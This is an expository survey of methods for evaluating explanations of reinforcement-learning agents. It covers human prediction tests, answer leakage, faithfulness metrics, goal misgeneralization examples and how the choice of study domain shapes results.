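Participants' knowledge of the game is harder to control for. A strong chess player can often predict a strong chess program's move by working out the best one, without knowing how the program chose it. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) addressed a similar problem with programs that classify film reviews and personal records. They included equal numbers of cases that the program got right and wrong, so that participants could not succeed by working out the correct label themselves. A test of the soldier could likewise include situations in which it blunders.

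Hase and Bansal also separated the effect of explanations from the effect of examples. Their participants studied 16 examples of the program's decisions and took a prediction test, then studied the same examples with explanations and took the test again. New examples could not account for any improvement, though a second look at the old ones could account for some of it. Shymanski and colleagues want studies to include placebic explanations as well, because outperforming a group that receives no explanations is too easy.

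### From one move to the whole plan

The most obvious objection to next-action prediction is that one move may reveal little about a long plan. Someone could correctly predict "north" many times without realising that the soldier was guarding a farmer. Gyevnar and Towers accept this and propose testing longer-term understanding alongside next-action prediction.

In goal prediction, researchers write several reward functions and train a separate agent on each. They show a participant one agent's explanation and ask which goal that agent was pursuing. For the soldier, the options might be to protect the farmer, to only kill skeletons or to die as soon as possible. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used a simple version in which a Pac-Man agent won either by eating the ghost or by eating all the food, so a random guess had a 50% chance of being right. In *GANterfactual-RL*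 (2023), participants instead picked the two sources of reward that mattered most to an agent.

Towers and colleagues asked people to choose which of four goals an agent had in Ms. Pac-Man. They wanted goals that were easy to understand and led to visibly different play. They generated each agent's explanation for the same 20 scenes, so the scene alone could not reveal the goal. Participants still had their own expectations. When told only the agent's next action, they chose "survive" 144 times out of 400, although it was correct 100 times. Favouring one answer inflates the score for that goal, just as favouring "north" inflates the score for one action.

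Goal prediction takes more work than next-action prediction because researchers must train an agent for every goal. It also assumes each agent learnt the goal its designers rewarded. The corridor robot never learnt to look for the key but still earned full reward, so a participant who answered "fetch the key" would score a point for describing the robot incorrectly.

Sub-goal prediction covers the stages in between. Participants might have to say whether the soldier is about to cross the nearest bridge, kill the skeleton in front of it or head for the skeletons' cave. This may be the most useful question for a developer trying to find out where a long plan went wrong. But researchers have no agreed definition of a sub-goal, so the answer key depends on their own labels.

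Researchers can avoid labelling by asking people to predict events. In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) showed experienced players a moment from a strategy game and asked what would happen a few steps later. The answers could be checked against the recording. The study was exploratory, with only eight participants. Researchers can also explain sub-goals and measure the effect on a task. *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems* (2022) found that people who received such explanations detected and avoided more of an assistant's poor suggestions. Both methods produce results that researchers can score, though neither identifies the agent's "true" sub-goal.

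### Asking what would have changed the decision

In a counterfactual question, participants identify a change to the situation that would alter the agent's action. Formally, they look for a new state s′ in which π(s′) differs from π(s) or equals a particular action A. They can choose from a list of changes or edit the scene themselves. For the soldier, the list might include removing the nearest skeleton, removing the farther bridge and moving the farmer. In Gyevnar and Towers's example, moving the farmer three squares closer makes the farmer easier to protect and leaves the soldier time to attack the nearest skeleton.

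Researchers can easily check whether a change works by running the policy on the altered scene, but finding the smallest change that works is much harder. A map with 100 squares, each of which could change in five ways, has 500 possible single changes and 123,750 possible pairs of changes.

Participants in *Rules or Weights?* (2026) had to change one detail of a case so that an AI system would give a different answer. Hase and Bansal made the change themselves and asked participants to predict the new answer. Their version is easier to run with many people, but it does not test whether someone can find the detail that affects the answer.

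### When the explanation contains the answer

Each of these tests rules out some explanations because they contain the answer, a problem known as answer leakage. The soldier's own words could spoil all four tests:

| Test | What the participant must say | Explanation that gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | What the soldier will do next | "I'm going north to protect the farmer." |
| Goal | What it is trying to achieve overall | "My job is to keep the farmer alive." |
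| Sub-goal | What it is trying to do over the next few moves | "I'm heading for the nearest bridge." |
| Counterfactual | What change would make it attack | "I'd attack if the farmer were three squares closer." |

The first of these resembles the rationales that people liked in the Frogger studies, so next-action prediction cannot fairly test a rationale on the move it describes. Gyevnar and Towers consider it an advantage of sub-goal prediction that an explanation can mention the next action or the final goal without giving away the answer.

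The problem is severe in *ReShap* (2026), where 50 people looked at scenes from Ms. Pac-Man and used a decision tree to work out which action it would output. In one worked example, feature 13 is 6.81, which is above 0.81, so the reader goes right. Features 7 and 11 are below their thresholds, so the reader goes left twice and arrives at action 7. Someone who had never heard of Ms. Pac-Man could follow these steps. The test can establish whether people can read the tree, but a high score would not mean that they understood the strategy or could predict a move without seeing the tree.

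Hase and Bansal explain some cases and test people on others, because many explanations directly reveal the program's output. They point out that three earlier studies used the same cases for both. Madumal and colleagues avoided this problem by testing people on new clips. Separating the cases also lets researchers test rationales and counterfactual explanations, because the explanation of one move need not reveal the next.

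This remedy does not work for goal prediction, because an agent has the same overall goal in every scene. An explanation can also reveal the goal without stating it. In the Ms. Pac-Man experiment, one kind of explanation listed the rewards that the agent expected. Only the agent trained to lose a life expected negative rewards, so participants could identify it from the minus signs.

### Time, teamwork and conflict

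Response times are easy to record and can indicate how much effort an explanation demands, but they are very noisy. Participants may answer quickly because the explanation is clear or because they aren't reading it, and slowly because they are confused or thinking carefully. Towers and colleagues used a hidden timer and found that correct answers took longer than wrong ones for one of their four kinds of explanation, so it would have been a mistake to treat faster answers as better there.

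Time is therefore most informative when researchers record it alongside accuracy. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022) reports both measures, along with ratings of trust, for 286 people who answered questions about short texts with help from a virtual assistant. The experiment compared seven kinds of explanation with no explanation. It shows that one study can measure time, accuracy and trust together, although it did not involve an agent that takes a sequence of actions.

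When people work with agents, researchers can measure how well they perform together. Gyevnar and Towers imagine a person playing the farmer. The soldier explains that it is about to cross the bridge because a skeleton is coming from the south. The farmer moves closer, which leaves the soldier free to fight while the farming continues. If such explanations help, the pair should end the game with a higher score.

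They cite a chess experiment as an example of this measure, which they call task completion. In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) gave 40 fairly strong players 15 puzzles, some with a saliency map that highlighted the pieces behind a chess program's move. Players solved 57% of the puzzles without a map and 72% with the researchers' own type of map. They solved only 41% with maps made by Greydanus and colleagues' method, apparently because these highlighted irrelevant pieces. Puri and colleagues describe a third type as marginally better than no map, but by their own figures, players using it solved only 25% of the puzzles and took the longest. The researchers could tell that some maps made players do worse only because they had included puzzles without a map.

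A good map in this experiment also works as a hint, since it points to the pieces involved in the right move. The improvement shows that the map helped people solve the puzzle, but they could have used it without understanding the program. A high task score may also owe nothing to the explanation, because a skilled person or a capable agent may do well without one.

Interrupting people to test their understanding can distract them and make them perform worse, so *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) measured understanding and teamwork in separate experiments. The paper studied people and a robot teammate building a house in Minecraft. To measure understanding, the researchers had 48 people watch about ten minutes of play under each of three conditions. They interrupted every two minutes to ask what the robot would do next, what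 it would do if its inputs changed, or which inputs would produce an action the person wanted. In the teamwork experiment, explanations helped novices but made experts do worse.

The last measure is conflict between teammates. Researchers would count how often teammates misunderstand each other, attempt the same job or get in each other's way. In the farming game, the soldier and the farmer might stay side by side for safety, so no crops get planted. Conflict matters in practice, but it is difficult to measure because what counts as conflict depends on the task. A low count also doesn't necessarily mean that teammates worked well together, since a person who stands in a corner all game will never block anyone.

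### What scores leave out

These measures suit some audiences better than others. Gyevnar and Towers designed the prediction tests mainly for debugging, which developers usually do. Online workers who predict a soldier's next step are doing a proxy task, an artificial task that stands in for the real use of an explanation. Their scores do not show that a developer could find a fault faster or that a passenger could tell when to take the wheel.

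Scores can also miss effects that matter to users. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, had 200 people predict how a program would classify the sentiment of texts. Explanations changed how predictable the program seemed but not how well people predicted it, so the scores alone would suggest that the explanations had done nothing. Making the program more random made people's predictions worse but did not make the program seem less predictable.

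Gyevnar and Towers agree that studies should keep ratings, but they reject using ratings alone to claim that an explanation works. Ratings can help researchers learn whether people are likely to adopt a system and whether their confidence matches their performance. A mismatch is a warning, because an explanation that leaves people confident and wrong may be worse than none.

A high score does not prove that an explanation is true, either. Someone who wrongly believes that a corridor robot is looking for the key will still predict all its moves in the usual layout. A prediction test can reveal a false explanation only if it includes a situation in which the true and false explanations lead to different predictions, such as a corridor with the key moved.

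## The case for checking explanations without human judges

Researchers could move the key in the corridor and run the policy in the new layout to identify the robot that never learnt to look for it. They would not need any participants. Some researchers want to test the truth of all explanations this way. They accept that people can report whether an explanation is clear or helpful, but argue that people's approval cannot establish whether it is faithful.

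### Two frogs and one clip

Suppose a participant watches a clip in which a frog on a road steps left on its second move, when a car is two squares away. The explanation is "I moved left because a car was near." The participant can't see the computation that produced the move, and at least two accounts fit what they can see. The policy may respond to nearby cars, or it may have memorised "left" as the second move because that move always worked in training.

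Software can separate the two accounts by deleting the car and running the policy again:

| Policy | Second move with the car | Second move without the car |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to cars | Left | Up |
| Memorised the move | Left | Left |

The clip shows only the move with the car. If both frogs appear in identical clips with identical explanations, people have no basis for rating them differently, so:

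P(approval | responds to cars) = P(approval | memorised the move)

Participants are equally likely to approve of the explanation whichever of the two accounts is true, so their approval does not change the odds between the accounts. Recruiting a thousand participants instead of fifty would only measure the explanation's appeal more precisely. People who had also watched the frog on an empty road would know more, but only because of the extra clip.

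Deleting the car is also an incomplete test. If the frog still steps left, the explanation is false for that move. If it goes up instead, the move was not memorised, but the policy might respond to any moving object, not just cars.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced a real example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "move right" fitted the agent's behaviour equally well. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end. The coin had also always been next to a wall in training, so the researchers ran further tests before favouring "move right" over "move to the wall".

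A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), shows that such a test is easy to misread. Its agent still got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a simple program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, so the agent's result is little evidence that it was looking for the coin.

### What approval measures

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers should not use human judgement to measure faithfulness, because anyone who understood a program well enough to judge an explanation of it would not need the explanation. They conclude that human judgement measures plausibility instead. They also object to scoring explanations against answers written by people, because those answers reflect what people think the program should have done. They wrote about programs that process language, but their reasoning also applies to agents.

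Experts may also reject a correct explanation when a program uses a real pattern that they do not know about (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026, *Explainable AI needs formalization*).

Jacovi and Goldberg extend their objection to tests of how well people perform a task. They imagine a heat map that highlights random meaningful words when a program is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the first kind more convincing, so they trust the program at the right times and make better decisions. Yet the highlights have nothing to do with the program's reasoning. Researchers could correctly conclude from a study that this heat map is useful, but they would be wrong to infer that it is faithful.

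In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) warns that developers who optimise explanations to satisfy people may, deliberately or not, produce ones that are "misleading but plausible". Lipton compares this to colleges attributing admissions decisions to virtues such as leadership, which often disguises racial or gender discrimination. One system Lipton discusses learns from human players' explanations, as the Frogger rationale generator does, so its accounts of an agent may not be faithful either.

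Lipton still sees a use for post-hoc explanations, which can give people helpful information without revealing how a program works. But Lipton wants researchers to state what an explanation is for and show that it serves that purpose.

### Using a readable policy instead

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should replace black boxes with readable models when the stakes are high. A completely faithful explanation would be equivalent to the original model, which would make the original unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, a user cannot tell whether a particular decision falls in the other 10%.

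Even perfect agreement would not be enough, because two models can give the same answers for different reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a simple model that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so an approximation could use race to reproduce the predictions of a program that used only those two. Rudin suggests calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

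As an alternative, Rudin presents a model with three if-then rules, based on age and past crimes, that is as accurate as COMPAS. The equivalent for an agent is the one-question decision tree that controls the corridor robot directly. However, Rudin's evidence comes mainly from tables of meaningful features. Many agents play from raw images, where readable policies may not match the performance of black boxes as easily. Lipton adds that a deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to test even supposedly readable models, because earlier claims that models were readable have proved doubtful.

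An explanation that claims little can be true even if it leaves out nearly everything about the policy, so Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong is also too strong. One example is "The frog would have gone up if the car had not been there." Anyone who can run the policy on the same scene with the car removed can check it.

### Measuring fidelity and stability

Researchers have turned checks of this kind into scores. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a common one, which measures how far the agent's performance falls when researchers remove the features or states that an explanation marks as critical. Removing the same number of unimportant features or states should make little difference.

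Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) assembled *XRL-Bench*, a standard set of tests for six games. The simplest game describes each state with four numbers, while a commercial basketball game uses 520. The team chose not to rely on human raters because rating takes time and money, raters' conclusions vary with their skill, and raters may reward persuasiveness.

The tests measure the faithfulness (also called fidelity) of explanations that score the importance of each feature of the state. Two of them mask features by replacing them with a fixed value, such as zero, and record how often the agent still chooses the same action. If an explanation is faithful, the agent should change its action often when the features scored as important are masked, and rarely when the unimportant ones are.

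Two other measures add a little random noise to features instead. The Prediction Gap on Important features (PGI) is:

PGI = average of |f(x) − f(x′)|

Here x is the original state and f(x) is the agent's output for it, such as its score for stepping left. The altered state x′ is x with noise added to the k features that the explanation ranks highest. The Prediction Gap on Unimportant features (PGU) uses the same formula but adds noise to the k lowest-ranked features. A faithful explanation should have a high PGI and a low PGU.

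For the frogs, let c be the distance to the nearest car and t the move number. Both equal 2 in the clip. Suppose the score for stepping left is 1 − 0.2c for the frog that responds to cars and 1 − 0.2t for the frog that memorised the move. Both frogs then give left a score of 0.6. The explanation ranks the car's distance first and the move number second, and k is 1. For simplicity, let the noise add or subtract 0.5 with equal probability.

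For the frog that responds to cars, changing c to 1.5 or 2.5 changes the score to 0.7 or 0.5. The PGI is therefore (0.1 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.1. Changing t has no effect, so the PGU is 0. For the other frog, the results are reversed:

| Policy | Score for left in the clip | PGI of the car explanation | PGU of the car explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to cars | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Memorised the move | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 |

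The same explanation passes for one frog and fails for the other, although a viewer of the clip could not tell them apart.

Stability is whether an explanation stays much the same when the state changes slightly. Xiong and colleagues measure it with Relative Input Stability (RIS):

RIS = maximum of ‖(e − e′) / e‖ / max(‖(x − x′) / x‖, ε)

The importance scores are e before the change and e′ after it. The double bars denote the overall size of a set of changes, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If a 10% change in the state changes the explanation by 20%, the ratio is 2. RIS is the highest such ratio among nearby states, so lower is better. RIS does not measure whether an explanation is correct, since a method that always gave the car the same importance would get a perfect score of 0 for both frogs.

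The fidelity measures can also rank the same methods differently. Xiong and colleagues compared seven methods on Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent lands a spacecraft. Their own method, TabularSHAP, came first on both masking measures and fifth on both noise measures, while an older method, TabularLIME, did the reverse. The team attributes TabularSHAP's weaker results to the noise measures, arguing that perturbation lacks a solid theoretical basis. That may be right, but masking also perturbs the state, so the same objection applies to the measures that favour TabularSHAP.

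Masking can mislead. Replacing the car's distance with zero puts the car on top of the frog. The score for stepping left rises to 1, and the frog steps left as before. The car therefore counts as irrelevant under this measure, even though it is the only thing that affects this frog's choice. Research on image classifiers has found similar problems. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that faithfulness measures often rank methods differently, and that a deliberately absurd method called Fake-CAM can outscore leading ones.

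A successful repair can support an explanation in a way that a high rating cannot. In the game Naraka: Bladepoint, computer-controlled players attacked twice before using a particular skill, whereas experts attack once. TabularSHAP, an explanation method, indicated that the agents delayed the skill because the game listed it as unavailable. Engineers traced this to a programming error, and after they fixed it the agents learnt the expert sequence. This is a single case, chosen by the method's developers.

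### Testing explanations in words

Importance scores are easy to test because they refer to particular features, but a written explanation first has to be broken into claims that software can test. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, did this for Crafter, an open-world game in which the agent gathers resources and makes tools. They trained three agents with different rewards, which favoured finding diamonds, hoarding items or leaving monsters alone. A large language model then drafted explanations of the agents' behaviour.

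Suppose a draft explanation includes the claim that the agent made a stone pickaxe because it prioritised gathering iron. The system removes the iron-related features from the state and runs the policy again. If the agent still makes the pickaxe, the system removes or rewrites the claim.

In a separate scoring step, a language model derives five predictions from the finished explanation, each giving a change to the state and the action that should follow. The policy then runs on each edited state, and the faithfulness score is the share of predictions that come true. Without verification, the language model's explanations scored about 0.99 for fluency but only 0.14 to 0.18 for faithfulness. Verification raised faithfulness to 0.46. When the model only reflected on its draft and rewrote it, faithfulness was 0.18, so the improvement came from testing the claims.

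The system checks explanations with the same kind of edit used to score them, which probably gives it an advantage. The predictions also differ between explanations, so some may face easier tests. Still, the results are strong evidence that fluency is a poor guide to faithfulness. In one pair of examples, two agents took the same action in the same state under different decision rules.

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023) describes a related check for programs that explain their own predictions. Researchers look for an edit to the input that changes the prediction, then see whether the new explanation reflects the edit.

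### Defining what an explanation must establish

These tests depend on a clear definition of an important feature, which Haufe and colleagues argue researchers often lack. They illustrate the problem with a program that has to predict Y from two features, X₁ and X₂, where X₁ = Y − X₂. The program can predict Y perfectly by adding the two features, so it needs X₂ even though X₂ by itself is unrelated to Y.

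In a medical example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a program may need a patient's age to interpret a reading. An explanation that marks age as important would pass a removal test, because the program does worse without the patient's age. But a doctor who concluded from this that age was linked to the disease would be wrong.

Haufe and colleagues therefore want researchers to begin with what a user needs to know and formally define a correct answer before designing a method. Researchers would then analyse the method mathematically and test it on data with known answers. A regulator checking whether race unduly affects hiring decisions needs a different definition from a developer looking for unused inputs. Haufe and colleagues admit that researchers cannot easily prove that a definition captures what users meant, so they recommend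 developing definitions with people from several professions.

Other researchers have made narrower proposals. Jacovi and Goldberg propose measuring faithfulness by degree instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict, because any simplified account will be wrong in some cases. Kim and colleagues call a tool inherently faithful if running the model can show whether the tool's central claim is true. Running the model can test "the frog goes up if the car disappears", but not "the frog was being careful".

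### Faithful explanations that nobody can follow

One reply to this view is that a faithful explanation may be useless to non-experts, as Q-values often are. Qing and colleagues warn that measures without human feedback may be imprecise. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they would need a study with people to confirm that their more faithful explanations improve understanding. Likewise, only an experiment with people can establish whether they can read a formal specification of an agent's behaviour.

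This is a good reason to test explanations on people as well, but people's approval doesn't show that an explanation is accurate. Milani and colleagues want researchers to test both whether explanations are useful and whether they are accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg ask only that researchers keep the two tests separate.

### Scenes the agent has never met

A more technical reply is that edited states may be unlike anything in the agent's training. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives the example of a program trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, researchers replace it with a blank marker. The marker never appeared in training, so the program's response depends largely on accidents such as its random starting values, and the importance score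 partly measures those accidents. Move number 2.5 in the frog calculation has the same problem, since no such move exists.

*AttributionLab* (2023) tested standard faithfulness measures on networks whose workings the researchers had designed and therefore knew. The measures agreed much less with those known workings when the altered inputs were unfamiliar to the network.

Hase and colleagues propose including altered inputs in training. Across six sets of texts, this lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points. But training this way produces a different model, so it cannot help someone check an agent already in use.

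Atrey and colleagues instead change the underlying state of the game and use the game to draw the new scene. They tested a popular claim about Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. A saliency map highlighted a gap in the wall, which suggested that the agent was aiming for it. When the researchers mirrored the wall, the highlighting did not move with the gap. The team also found 46 claims about agents in papers using saliency maps, and only three had more direct experimental support.

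Even a properly drawn scene may be unfamiliar to the agent, and some tests require an unfamiliar scene. The CoinRun agent had only seen coins at the end of a level, so "get the coin" and "move right" explained its behavior equally well. Testing it only on familiar levels would not have shown which explanation was false.

An agent may behave erratically in an unfamiliar scene, so researchers learn more from claims that predict a specific new action. If the frog steps left to avoid a car on its right, it should step right when the car is on its left. A frog behaving erratically might also stop stepping left, but it would be less likely to step right.

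### Letting people make the predictions

Supporters of performance tests can reply that people can expose a false explanation by using it to make predictions. Suppose participants are told that the frog moved because of the car, then asked to predict its second move on an empty road. They will probably choose "up". If the frog memorised the move, it will go left, and these participants may do worse than a group that received no explanation, which would be evidence against the explanation.

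The next-action tests that Gyevnar and Towers recommend could check explanations without asking participants to judge them. Participants use an explanation to predict the agent's next action, and researchers compare the prediction with what the policy does. Doshi-Velez and Kim called this method forward simulation, and Jacovi and Goldberg themselves include it in their survey of how researchers assess faithfulness. Kim and colleagues have a language model make the predictions instead of people.

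The argument against judging explanations by people's approval still allows some tests that involve people. But people's predictions are imperfect evidence, because participants may misunderstand a true explanation or overlook an error in a false one. This is why some researchers give people false explanations on purpose.

No new scene can distinguish between accounts that always predict the same action. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general result about this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, while studying how to infer people's goals from their behaviour. They treat behaviour as the product of a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward function into a policy. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and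 always produces that policy.

A complete record of the frog's moves in every possible scene would fit both a frog that aims to survive and plans well and a frog that aims to die and plans in exactly the wrong way. Deleting the car from a scene can show whether the frog's move depended on it, but a claim about the frog's goal also requires an assumption about how the frog plans.

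## Why studies use games, driving and grid worlds

A domain is the game, simulation or real setting in which an agent acts. Researchers mostly study agents in domains they control completely, partly to save money and partly because their tests require conditions that seldom occur in ordinary life. For example, it is easy to delete a car from a Frogger scene, but impossible to delete one from a motorway and send the same driver past again.

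### What a domain has to supply

Participants have to learn the rules quickly, because an online survey may last only 15 minutes. They also have to recognise what the agent is doing, which is easy in a maze or on a road, where each action is a simple movement. Strategy games are harder to follow. Madumal and colleagues had to teach participants to recognise a StarCraft II agent's actions before asking them to predict any.

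Researchers need a correct answer to score participants' responses against. The tests that Gyevnar and Towers recommend can require a short list of actions, an agent trained for each possible goal, an editable scene or a score for teamwork.

Simulators make these studies practical to run. Towers and colleagues trained each of their four Ms. Pac-Man agents for 10 million steps, which a simulator can run without wearing out a vehicle or endangering anyone. They then used 20 scenes to produce 80 questions with known answers.

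### The reasons researchers give

Ehsan and colleagues chose Frogger because it is a simple Markovian environment, which they consider a stepping stone towards real settings. In a Markovian environment, the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next, so a player can choose a move without knowing the history of the game. They add that the seven-by-seven window around the frog is usually enough to play well and to explain a move. A rationale therefore rarely has to mention anything far away or far in the future, which makes Frogger convenient for collecting explanations but an undemanding test of them.

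Towers and colleagues chose Ms. Pac-Man because it is well known and has several sources of reward. One agent earned a point for each dot it ate, another earned half a point for each step it survived, and another lost half a point for each step it survived. The team wanted goals that ranged from intuitive to counterintuitive, because a developer looking for a fault may have to recognise behaviour that makes no sense to a person.

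Driving needs even less introduction. In *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023) simulated a car on a three-lane highway. They reasoned that most people have driven or been passengers, and so already have an idea of how a car should behave. To test whether people learned from an explanation how this particular car behaved, they asked 231 participants to predict its actions before and after receiving one. Each participant saw the same driving policy as a decision tree, one of two written versions of the tree, or program code.

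Chess puzzles have indisputable answers. Each puzzle that Shymanski and colleagues used had one correct sequence of two moves, with a single reply by the computer in between. Participants needed to know only the basic rules, and the program highlighted the legal moves for any piece they selected. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves to keep them consistent, so the experiment tested whether explanations can teach chess and did not test a chess program's ability to explain its own moves.

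Search and rescue offers a natural reason for a person to need an explanation. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, simulated a robot inside a damaged building and a commander outside with an old map. Rubble may have blocked some paths and opened others. Suppose the commander's map shows a route of six stages through a hall, but rubble fills the hall and the best remaining route has nine. The robot takes nine stages, which looks wasteful to the commander. In symbols, the problem arises when:

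C_H(π_R) > C_H(π_H)

Here π_R is the robot's best plan, π_H is the best plan on the human commander's map, and C_H is the cost of a plan according to that map. The robot can resolve the conflict by telling the commander about the hall. An explanation is minimally complete if it contains the fewest corrections that make the robot's plan the best one on the commander's map too. Participants playing the commander had to say whether a plan was the best available or merely reached the goal, and software could calculate the correct answer.

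The same domain let the team compare computed explanations with those people give. Students played the robot and annotated a teammate's faulty map to justify 12 plans. Twelve students were free to choose what to include, and most of their explanations listed every difference between the maps. Another ten were told to use as little information as necessary, and they mostly gave minimally complete explanations.

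Some researchers write a story instead of building a simulation. Ehsan and colleagues describe a dome whose robots fetch food, and Winikoff describes a robot that makes pancakes. A story gives the robot's actions a purpose, and researchers don't have to train an agent. However, participants can't check an explanation against anything the story leaves out, so stories are better for studying preference than accuracy.

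| Domain | Judgement it permits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Frogger | Whether a reason fits a move | The reason is usually close to the frog |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Which goal an agent is pursuing | People may assume the agent wants what a player wants |
| Simulated highway | What the car will do next | People may predict good driving instead of this car's driving |
| Chess puzzles | Whether an explanation helps someone find the move | Skilled players may not need the explanation |
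| StarCraft II | What the agent will do next | The actions take time to learn |
| Search-and-rescue maps | Whether a plan is the best available | The maps leave out most of what matters in a disaster |
| Invented grid worlds | Next action, goal, sub-goal or what would change a decision | Success may not carry over to any real task |
| Imagined robots | Which explanation people prefer | There is no behaviour to check |
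| Web and coding agents | Whether finished work is correct | The right answer may be costly to establish or open to dispute |

### How the choice shapes the answers

A familiar game takes less time to explain, but participants bring their own strategies to it. Towers and colleagues suspect that their participants chose "survive" too often because people would rather believe an agent is trying to live or eat than trying to die, though they want further research to confirm this. An invented game might weaken such habits, but it would need a longer tutorial.

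Some tasks give participants a hint they would not get in real life. Shymanski and colleagues introduced forks and pins before the puzzles, and every puzzle contained one or the other. Participants could therefore look for a tactic they knew was there, which a player in an ordinary game usually can't do.

Good decisions can also look irrational to someone with less information. Chakraborti and colleagues describe an alternative to explanation in which the robot follows a plan close to what the commander expects, even if a better plan exists. If participants rated that robot more highly, they would be rewarding it for fitting its plan to an outdated map. To test whether an explanation corrects a false expectation, researchers need cases in which the sensible action looks wrong.

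The clip that participants see matters too. Tambwekar and Gombolay made two one-minute videos of the same driving policy, one in which the car crashed and one in which it reached the finish. The explanations described the policy equally well in both cases, but the outcome could affect how people saw an explanation and how useful it was to them. A study with only one clip could not separate that effect from the quality of the explanation. Short clips can also leave out part of an agent's plan. If participants judge only the corridor robot's first move, their answers can't show whether an explanation conveyed the whole trip.

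### Predicting an answer and making a decision

Even a study in a well-chosen domain can mislead if participants do something that real users would not. The best-known evidence comes from *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), which studied a decision aid that judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients on a plate of food. The researchers simulated the aid's answers instead of using a real AI, and it did not act in sequence as an agent would. It was wrong about 6 of 24 plates.

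The aid gave two kinds of explanation. One showed four photographs of plates it had classed as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised. Either could reveal a mistake, as when the aid grouped churros and chocolate with sweet potato fries and barbecue sauce, or mistook apples and beets for avocados and bacon.

In the first experiment, which used a proxy task, participants learnt the true fat content of each plate, read the explanation and predicted what the aid would decide. The researchers analysed data from 183 people, each of whom saw 12 plates with photographs and 12 with ingredients.

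In the second experiment, people judged the plates for themselves. Of the 102 analysed, 18 had no help, 19 saw the aid's recommendation alone and 65 saw it with explanations, again of both kinds. The results for the people who saw explanations differed sharply between the experiments:

| Measure | Predicting the aid's answer | Making the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation that more people trusted | Photographs (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
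| Explanation that more people preferred | Photographs (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
| Overall accuracy | 64% with either kind | No significant difference |
| Accuracy when the aid went wrong | 40% with photographs, 41% with ingredients | 63% with photographs, 48% with ingredients |

A designer who went by people's preferences would have chosen photographs after the first experiment and ingredients after the second, although ingredients left people less able to overrule bad advice. Accuracy in the proxy task would not have helped the designer choose, because it did not differ between the two.

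People without help were right 46% of the time, no better than chance. Those who saw only the aid's recommendation were right 68% of the time, and adding explanations raised this to 74%. The aid alone was right 75% of the time, so people given explanations still did no better than the aid.

Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to mental effort. People predicting the aid's answer had to study the explanations, and they found the ingredient lists more demanding. People making their own decisions could skip the explanation and accept the advice. A third study gave this idea some support. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, made the same decisions while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the photographs, as people in the proxy task had. Speaking may have made them examine explanations they would otherwise have skimmed.

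The two main experiments differed in more than attention. They used separate groups of people, the first paid $2 and the second $5, and the explanations in the second also stated the aid's recommendation. The researchers repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results, so chance is an unlikely cause, but these other differences remain possible causes.

Extending the finding to game-playing agents is an inference. Asking people to predict an agent's next action also forces them to study the explanation, which a passenger could ignore. High scores on such a test are therefore better evidence of what an attentive person can learn from an explanation than of what a busy person will learn.

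### Control or realism

Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that realistic experiments are expensive and might slow the field down, and they hope for cheaper methods that correctly predict results in real use. Gyevnar and Towers want standardised benchmarks so that researchers can compare explanations across studies. Shared grid worlds would allow such comparisons, but a method could score best on all of them and still not help a passenger in a self-driving car.

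The strongest argument for simple domains is that researchers can change one thing at a time. Tambwekar and Gombolay could show the same policy both crashing and succeeding, and researchers who suspect an explanation is false can test it by moving a key or deleting a car. Realistic studies without that control can mislead, as a study of passengers illustrates.

In Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025), *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, participants watched 30-second recordings of real traffic through a windscreen, including crashes and near-crashes. The researchers told them the car drove itself. Experts had already annotated each recording with the weather, the manoeuvres and who was at fault, which gave the researchers known answers. In the first study, 17 licensed drivers asked the "car" more than 300 questions, while a researcher secretly typed its replies.

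The second study had 83 participants and four conditions. People who received a written explanation and could also ask follow-up questions understood the decisions better than people who only watched or could only ask questions. A study set in a grid world could hardly have produced this useful evidence about what passengers want to know.

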